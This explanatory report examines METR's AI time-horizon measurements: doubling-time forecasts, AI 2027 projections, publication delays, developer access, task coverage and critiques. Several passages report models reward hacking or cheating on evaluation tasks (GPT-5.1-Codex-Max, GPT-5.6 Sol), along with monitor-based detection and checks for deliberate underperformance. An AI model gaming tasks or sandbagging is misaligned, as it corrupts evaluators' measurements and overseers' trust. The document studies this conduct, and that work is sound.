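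The milestone in this reasoning was an 80% horizon of one month, at which Greenblatt thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, and at that rate models would take about four years to reach the milestone. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which Greenblatt thought about 25% likely. Even then, Greenblatt's median estimate was that AI would need about two more years to be able to do all research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to do the rest of AI research. So a doubling time of 135 days was fast compared with the past but too slow for most paths to full automation before 2029.

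Greenblatt did not expect a slowdown either. Growth at or somewhat above the old trend made it more likely that fast progress would continue for years and less likely that AI had begun to level off after GPT-4.

Other evidence suggested that the faster rate would last. Kwa and colleagues had allowed for a one-time boost, but they thought training models to act as agents was more likely to raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared its software tasks with other intellectual work. Horizons for maths contests, science questions and competitive programming were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. METR's own tasks fit this pattern, with horizons of about 100 minutes that had doubled roughly every 4 months since 2024.

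This makes it harder to attribute the faster trend to a peculiarity of METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether the trend would last. All these tests have answers that a program can check, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. A burst of such training could therefore raise scores on all of them at once, even if the gains were temporary.

### Opus 4.5 and its interval

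Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was 78% longer than the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The article also reported METR's view that the estimate's upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited test data.

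To set an upper bound on a model's horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), so some of the artificial data sets in the bootstrap contained few long tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed. The curves fitted to those sets gave very high horizons.

In November, METR had already checked how long a horizon the suite could measure. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The answer was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks suspected of being faulty. The upper bound of Opus 4.5's interval was higher than both figures. METR's enlarged suite narrowed that interval in January 2026.

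Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, while GPT-5's was about 5 times, because Opus 4.5's chance of success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, β measures how steep this fall is, and it is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is about 43%, compared with 26% for GPT-5, but GPT-5's is slightly higher on a one-minute task.

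The size of the year's progress therefore depends on which horizon one uses. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon rose from 20 to 27 minutes, a pace that would double it in about 17 months. The flatter curve exaggerates this difference by lowering the fitted 80% horizon.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was 6.1 months if the lower figure was right and 3.5 months if the higher one was. Uncertainty about this one model therefore covered almost the whole range of doubling times in dispute.

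Kwa also noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which would mean a doubling every 3.5 months. But Kwa thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements, and did not adopt 3.5 months as the new doubling time. Kwa stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every 6 to 7 months.

### The AI 2027 curve at the end of the year

The AI Futures Project considered a third possibility, that the faster trend was the start of a curve that would keep steepening. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and a takeoff over the rest of that year.

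The project argued that people who get more time on a hard task usually do better, while an AI's score soon levels off. People handle long projects by breaking them into stages, remembering what they have learned and changing plans when something goes wrong. These skills work for a ten-year project much as they do for a one-year project. If AI systems acquire them, going from a one-year horizon to a much longer one might take less progress than going from a second to a day. In this account, the doubling time could fall even before AI did any AI research. The project modelled AI's speedup of research separately.

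Lifland and Jurkovic turned this into a forecast, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months after weighing doubling times of 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would shrink, 45% that they would stay constant and 10% that they would lengthen. Jurkovic, who works at METR, gave 40%, 50% and 10%. In the shrinking case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite by about December 2028.

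Measurements from 2025 could hardly have distinguished this curve from a steady exponential. Over nine months, a 15-minute horizon would grow to 60 minutes with a steady 4.5-month doubling time and to about 65 minutes with the shrinking doubling time. The longest 80% horizon METR measured in 2025 was about half an hour, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is well short of both figures and closer to the 37 minutes that a 7-month doubling time would give.

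The curve on the project's public graph was much higher, reaching an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. That was roughly eight times what METR had measured, but the project later said that it had drawn the curve wrongly. After adjusting for METR's change of task suite, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that METR's 80% horizons had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, so the same gains took about one and a half times as long. But they had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the original simulation, one that reached automated coding in March 2027.

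Matching that second path is weak evidence for AI 2027, because a path that steepens later can look ordinary in its first year and still arrive in 2027. The project's other comparisons were mostly less favourable. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%, and AI was speeding up AI companies' software research less than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Overall, the project judged that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

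The project's forecasts had already moved later for another reason. By December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in its April model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI would speed up AI research. The project planned to keep tracking time horizons but expected them to become harder to measure. It guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

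## Developer access, publication delay and gaps in the record, 2023 to 2026

The trend that readers saw in 2025 depended on which models METR had managed to test and when it published the results. Some models appeared on the graph the day they came out, but Claude Opus 4.5 took 25 days and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 77. Three strong models from spring 2026 were still missing that September. Some of the delay comes from measurement, and the rest depends on developers, who decide whether METR can start before a model's public release and how much of what it learns it may publish.

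### What one measurement involves

METR first has to get the model running. If the model is not yet public, METR restricts who can use it and works out the quirks of its API, the interface software uses to send the model text and receive its output. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, METR looks for a hosting company that runs it reliably and keeps no data, because a host that stored METR's private tasks could leak them into later training data.

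Next, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and to fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. The scaffold may be METR's own or a developer's product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The development tasks are separate from the larger test set because tuning the scaffold on the test tasks could raise a model's score on them without making the agent better at other tasks.

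METR launches six independent runs on each task in the test set, about 1,000 in all. This should take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run. At that limit, 1,000 runs could use up to 32 billion tokens, which makes free access from developers very valuable.

In the last stage, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for reward hacking in the runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which successes to change to failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27, of which METR judged 14 to be real cheating. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases by other models. The 14 runs were about 4% of those checked, but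 counting them as failures took about an hour off the model's time horizon. METR therefore can't safely skip the human review to publish sooner.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it is working to shorten it.

### From release to publication

METR keeps a dated log of the models it adds to its graph. The table compares those dates with the release dates of the main models from the leading American companies, leaving out open-weight models and a few secondary releases.

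| Model | Developer | Released | Entry in METR's log | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
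| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
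| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 (announced) | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

Two of the log's dates need adjusting. The log's entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated April, which matches the date of a separate report on the model, but METR's March 2025 announcement had already included it, 23 days after its release. The GPT-5 entry is dated a day before the model's release, but METR's report on it is dated the day of release, so the table counts the lag as zero.

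METR added four models to its time horizon graph within a day of their release. Since a measurement takes at least a week, METR must have started testing them before release. Grok 4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were added 11 to 15 days after release, which is about how long a measurement takes if METR starts on release day and has few problems.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took much longer. METR says only that its capacity is limited and some models have to wait. It may have held these two back for its enlarged task suite, since it added both within a week of announcing the suite on 29 January 2026. Until then, Opus 4.5 led the graph, although GPT-5.2 had been available since 11 December 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.2 was 6.6 hours, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*.

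The delays grew over the period. The median lag was one day for the seven models in the table that METR added in 2025 and 36 days for the seven it added in 2026, all of which took at least two weeks to appear. The graph doesn't show these delays because METR plots each model at its release date. GPT-5.2, for example, is plotted in December 2025 but wasn't on the graph until February 2026.

Published estimates may still change. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the graph on 20 February with a horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Anyone who extended the trend from the newest point during those 11 days started from a number about a fifth too high.

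### Missing models and the gap after May 2026

METR warns readers not to treat its graph as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that people will use to judge the risks of autonomous AI, and it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Whatever the reason for testing, METR publishes its estimate once the model is public and it is confident in the result.

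In September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. Another outside tester, SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, had spent eight days testing versions of GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April.

The graph doesn't show why a model is missing. The model may still be waiting to be tested, METR may have tested it and distrusted the result, or METR may never have had access to it. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model METR is testing, for which developer and on what schedule, and they refer to the model by a codename.

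Leaving a model out of the series can lower the measured frontier or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Suppose METR skips a model released in April with a horizon of 20 hours, and the next model to reach 20 hours comes out in June. The series then shows the frontier reaching that level two months late. If such gaps cluster among the newest models, they flatten the end of the trend, where an acceleration would first appear.

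The longest gap began after METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. Until then, METR had added models on 15 dates in 14 months, with at most 72 days between additions. Kinniment and colleagues published the next set of measurements on 20 November, 196 days after the May entry.

METR had tested at least two frontier models in between. In June it began running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual suite, but the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) published those estimates in a separate report and said that none of them was a robust measurement. In September it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Five tasks are far too few to fit the curve that gives a time horizon. By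 then the leading models were too capable for the usual suite, which METR considered unreliable above 16 hours.

A takeoff could go undetected during a gap of 196 days. If the frontier horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown about threefold in that time, but if the doubling time had fallen to two months in May, it would have grown about ninefold. For half a year, METR's series had no new points to distinguish these cases. The later measurements could fill in part of the history, but too late to serve as a warning.

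The record can also have gaps for older models. When METR moved to its larger task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its record, partly because developers had stopped offering some of them. Retiring a model therefore makes it harder for METR to connect old measurements to new ones.

### What developers let METR see

METR worked with developers before it introduced the time horizon. In March 2023, its team, then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had given the team several early versions of GPT-4 but no way to fine-tune them (train them further). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR made 12 of them in partnership with a developer. It made the other three, on Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's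 Qwen team, without any company's involvement.

METR's partners did not always give it early access to their models. Its report on GPT-4o came out in August 2024, 12 weeks after the model. Early access could also be short. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that was compiled with an AI model and spot-checked by hand. METR had about three weeks with o3, though OpenAI counted 15 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk.

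OpenAI gave METR more access for the GPT-5 evaluation. METR received the first version on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI also let METR look for problems in the model's reasoning (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and answered the questions on what METR called an assurance checklist. Reading the reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Because METR counts cheating as failure, access to the reasoning can change the published horizon. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI presents METR's time horizon evaluation as one of several outside tests that supplement its own.

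METR's account of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test shows how tight the schedule could be. On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. The next day OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning, but did not guarantee that it would keep none of the data. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat it as final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November.

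All the results in the report, except those on the early checkpoint, date from after the warning. METR therefore collected them within a week of learning that it should start again, and had a preliminary report ready in two days. Even with the setup work already done, this was less time than it normally needs.

METR also relied on several statements from OpenAI that it could not check. OpenAI said it had not suppressed the relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. The last statement bears directly on the time horizon, because with a much better internal scaffold the model could have done longer tasks than METR measured. As a check, METR ran the model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, where it did considerably worse, with a horizon below an hour. This gives some reassurance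 about OpenAI's public tools but does not cover any it kept internal.

METR read the model's reasoning in 81 runs, none of them on tasks from HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks in the suite. It found no sign that the model was holding back, but a sample that small could easily miss such behavior.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the result to the graph on 8 May, at least five weeks after the test. The log labels the entry "early" because the version Anthropic later offered its partners could have been stronger.

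The entry also shows that a model can be public in METR's sense without being generally available. Anthropic had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Outsiders without such a partnership could not repeat METR's test, whereas after an ordinary release anyone willing to pay for the tokens could at least try something similar.

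### Control over wording and timing

METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each open with a note on independence. METR worked unpaid under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. The arrangement for Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but METR wrote the first draft of a summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR (2026) signed off on the version that Anthropic printed in its own report on the model. METR had access to Opus 5.5 through the API for 10 business days.

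One objection is that the company under test can influence the result. A developer decides whether to offer early access, which checkpoint METR gets and how many days METR has to test it. It could time access so that bad news arrives after the launch publicity, or press for softer wording. METR also has a lot to lose if its free access ends. People were already complaining in 2024 that developers gave outsiders too little access, as in the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* on the forum LessWrong.

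METR replies that companies can share technical details only with evaluators they trust not to pass them on, so it is reasonable for companies to check reports for confidential material. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for such material but not approve conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the reviews. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August.

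OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat these evaluations as formal oversight that the public can rely on. METR has some protection because it refuses company money, and it also turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

A developer could use its veto to delay publication of a model's time horizon but could hardly suppress it permanently. METR can publish anything that depends only on access the public now has, so once a model is on general sale, METR can run the suite again and publish the result without permission. Developers can much more easily suppress judgements based on hidden reasoning or confidential answers, and measurements of a model that never goes on sale.

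The terms had improved somewhat by autumn 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

### Models in use before release

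Release dates also don't show how long a company used a model before selling it. METR's access dates give a minimum for that time. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 at least 28 days before release and a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at least 15 days before. The versions METR received may have been unfinished, but a company's researchers can use an unfinished model in their work. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the speedup will begin with models that are not yet on the graph.

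The size of the error depends on the delay and on the doubling time:

actual frontier ÷ published frontier = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of four months and a delay of two months, the exponent is one half and the ratio is about 1.4. A published frontier of 10 hours would then mean an actual frontier of about 14 hours. The table gives the ratio for other delays and doubling times:

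| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The delays before and after release add up. In its projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 60 days for internal use before release. It chose that figure before OpenAI had told it anything about internal use, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in its upper limit. If OpenAI also used GPT-5.2 internally for 60 days, the model had been in use for almost four months when METR published its horizon, 55 days after release. At a four-month doubling time, the longest horizon inside the leading companies would by then have been nearly twice that of the newest point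 on the graph.

A constant delay between finishing and releasing models moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope, but a changing delay would distort the doubling time. Suppose a company finishes one model a month before releasing it, and finishes the next, with a horizon eight times as long, four months before releasing it. If the releases are 12 months apart, the company made the gain in nine months. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so the graph shows a doubling time of four months when the true figure is three. A company that held its best models back for longer as they became more useful for research, or more dangerous to sell, would make an acceleration look smaller than it was. If a company shortened its delays, the graph would show an acceleration even if research had kept a steady pace.

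## The work the tasks cover and the work they leave out

METR's time horizons cover only one kind of work. The suites METR used in 2025 and early 2026 consist mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR designs these tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

Within those limits, the tasks vary a good deal. Some only require the agent to look up simple facts on Wikipedia, but many that take an hour or more are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

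Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which the original tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Automatic grading restricts the form of the answer, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good answer would be. No task involves working or competing with another agent. Few tasks require the agent to limit its use of a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake. The environment changes only when the agent changes it.

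These restrictions exclude more and more real work as tasks get longer. A METR researcher, replying to the April 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, observed that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or could do the whole job alone. He answered that the question has no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a person.

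### Level and slope

Narrow coverage could make the graph too high, too steep, or both. Suppose the horizon METR measures is always ten times as long as the horizon on the work that matters for a takeoff, such as AI research. Every point on the graph is then ten times too high for that work, but the doubling time is correct. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach any given horizon on that work about 13 months after reaching it on METR's tasks.

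If k grows, the slope is wrong too:

real doublings per year = measured doublings per year − log₂(yearly growth in k)

A measured doubling time of four months means three doublings a year. If k, the ratio of the measured time horizon to the horizon on real work, also doubles every year, the horizon on real work doubles only twice a year, or every six months. If k grows at a steady rate, a real acceleration would still appear as a bend in the measured trend. A false bend appears only if k starts to grow faster, for example because developers begin training heavily on tasks like METR's.

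### The same method on other work

In its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores others had published. Many sources gave only one overall percentage for each model, which is not enough to fit a curve. For these, METR assumed that every curve was as steep as the average one on its own tasks, where doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

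METR also began to account for people's failures, which the 2025 paper had ignored. People succeeded at 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse, so METR divided the human times by 0.72, which raised each task's estimated length by about 38%.

On OSWorld and on WebArena, which tests website use, the best models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on maths, science questions and programming. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Computer-use horizons were growing at about the same rate as the others, though, and METR put them about two years behind. That is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which would take about 23 months to close at one doubling every four months.

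Growth rates differed less across domains, with the large exception of Tesla's self-driving software. It improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, which is less than a third of the pace on the software and reasoning tests. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

For some kinds of work, a time horizon means very little. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but a longer video does not make a question much harder. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that this still puzzled him, because price should track an engineer's hours.

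One number therefore can't represent AI's ability in general. It is also little help in predicting when AI could automate research, because METR expects that date to depend on the last skills to be automated, and the study covered few domains with short horizons. The study included nothing resembling management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also suspected that people build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make the average slope too steep. Kwa concedes a similar problem with METR's own tasks. When METR wrote them, models could not yet do most of them but might manage them within a year or two.

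The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks time horizons separately for cybersecurity. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

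AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the suite could no longer set an upper bound on its time horizon.

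AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own 4.7. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that timed ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Three groups, each with its own human timings, therefore found doubling times of roughly four to six months since 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to have produced the faster trend. But AISI's tasks, like METR's, are self-contained problems with definite solutions, so the agreement is only weak evidence about progress on messier work.

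### Passing the tests and finishing the job

The best evidence on messier work begins with a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the results for 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, typically the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

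Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks took about that long. METR suspected that automatic grading explained part of the contradiction. To test this, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks alone from two of the projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji.

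METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that a maintainer could not have accepted any of them unchanged. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of them, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

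This was a small study, and METR's own staff judged the solutions. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software projects. The agent used a basic scaffold, and more careful instructions might have prevented some of the omissions.

METR answered several of these objections in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from real projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR sent them only solutions that had passed the automatic tests and counted the others as rejected. In a check on 27 bugs where solutions had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a solution to only one.

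Reviewers disagree about quality, so METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the gap appeared in all three projects.

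For a model with GPT-5's success curve, if the success rate at a given task length fell from 50% to 25% and the rest of the curve shifted with it, the time horizon would be about a quarter as long. That is nearly eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The study found much weaker evidence that the slope is wrong. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In the scikit-learn project, acceptance rates rose faster than automatic scores. These results lean towards the graph being slightly too steep, but they are also compatible with a graph that is too high and has the right slope.

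METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while a human developer would revise a solution after a maintainer's comments. The gap therefore does not show that models cannot write acceptable code.

The developer trial could have directly shown the rate of progress on real work if METR had been able to repeat it cleanly. METR began a repeat in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

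METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks they were meant to do without AI.

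METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed these developers up, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the effect of recent models as material. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no longer a good guide to AI's usefulness. But the trial can't show how fast the benefit grew, and it became harder to run as the tools improved.

A speedup is also different from a horizon. Kwa explains that to convert one into the other, researchers would need to know how long a person working with an AI spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand. A contributor to the time horizon paper guessed, in a reply to a critic, that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

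### Witkin's case against the graph

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the errors in METR's time-horizon series are so many and so entangled that the series supports almost no conclusion about how fast AI is improving.

No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself treats those tasks as closer to real work. Kwa accepts that the tasks are cleaner than real ones. The paper defends only the slope of the trend, which was about the same on both halves.

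Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that about a third of the full HCAST collection has published solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time horizon suite. Of these, eleven had published solutions and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would raise the horizon, and they would steepen the slope if newer models had memorised more. Witkin treats publication as near-proof of memorisation but does not show that any model had memorised an answer. Kwa does not discuss memorised solutions in the January note.

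Witkin's most serious criticism is that the human times are wrong. METR found its contractors mainly through its staff's professional networks and recorded about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they earned more by working slowly. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus.

The incentive to work slowly is weaker than this suggests. If a task takes people four hours on average and pays $100 an hour, the bonus for being fastest is the hourly rate times the average time, or $400. An extra hour earns $100, so it pays only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. Someone with no hope of being fastest could still be tempted, but they could earn the same $100 by starting another task, and METR found that the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

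The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work is better documented. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on problems from METR's software, so Witkin argues that a five-hour task might take an expert only one hour. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors, and also estimates that reasonable differences in timing rules could change horizons by more than 25%. METR responds by defining the horizon by a newcomer's time, which answers the objection only for readers who know the definition.

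Many readers told Witkin that such errors would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the errors vary with task length. Experts might be only slightly faster than contractors on very short tasks but much faster on long ones. Long tasks would then be shorter than METR thinks, and the true doubling time would be longer.

The size of this effect depends on which task lengths the error affects. Kwa notes that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If experts matched contractors on the shortest tasks and were five times faster on the longest, with the gap widening steadily in between, experts' times would span 11 doublings. A 7-month doubling time would then become about 8.5 months, which barely changes the long-run trend. But if the whole fivefold gap arose between the 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, an apparent gain of four doublings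 in that range would really be 1.7. Kwa concedes that this is a risk for 2025.

The little direct evidence available suggests the opposite of Witkin's guess. When METR timed contractors on six SWE-bench bugs, unfamiliarity slowed them proportionally more on the short bugs. If that holds generally, measuring against experts would make the trend steeper.

Witkin also correctly points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. Replying to readers at Transformer, which published the essay, Witkin rejected METR's comparison of domains as independent support because many of those benchmarks also use guessed human times and AI companies train for all of them. Witkin advises readers to conclude nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering. That goes too far, since an error would have to grow more than a thousandfold to account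 for the whole rise since 2019, but the argument does weaken narrower claims about the latest year or two.

### Fourteen tasks

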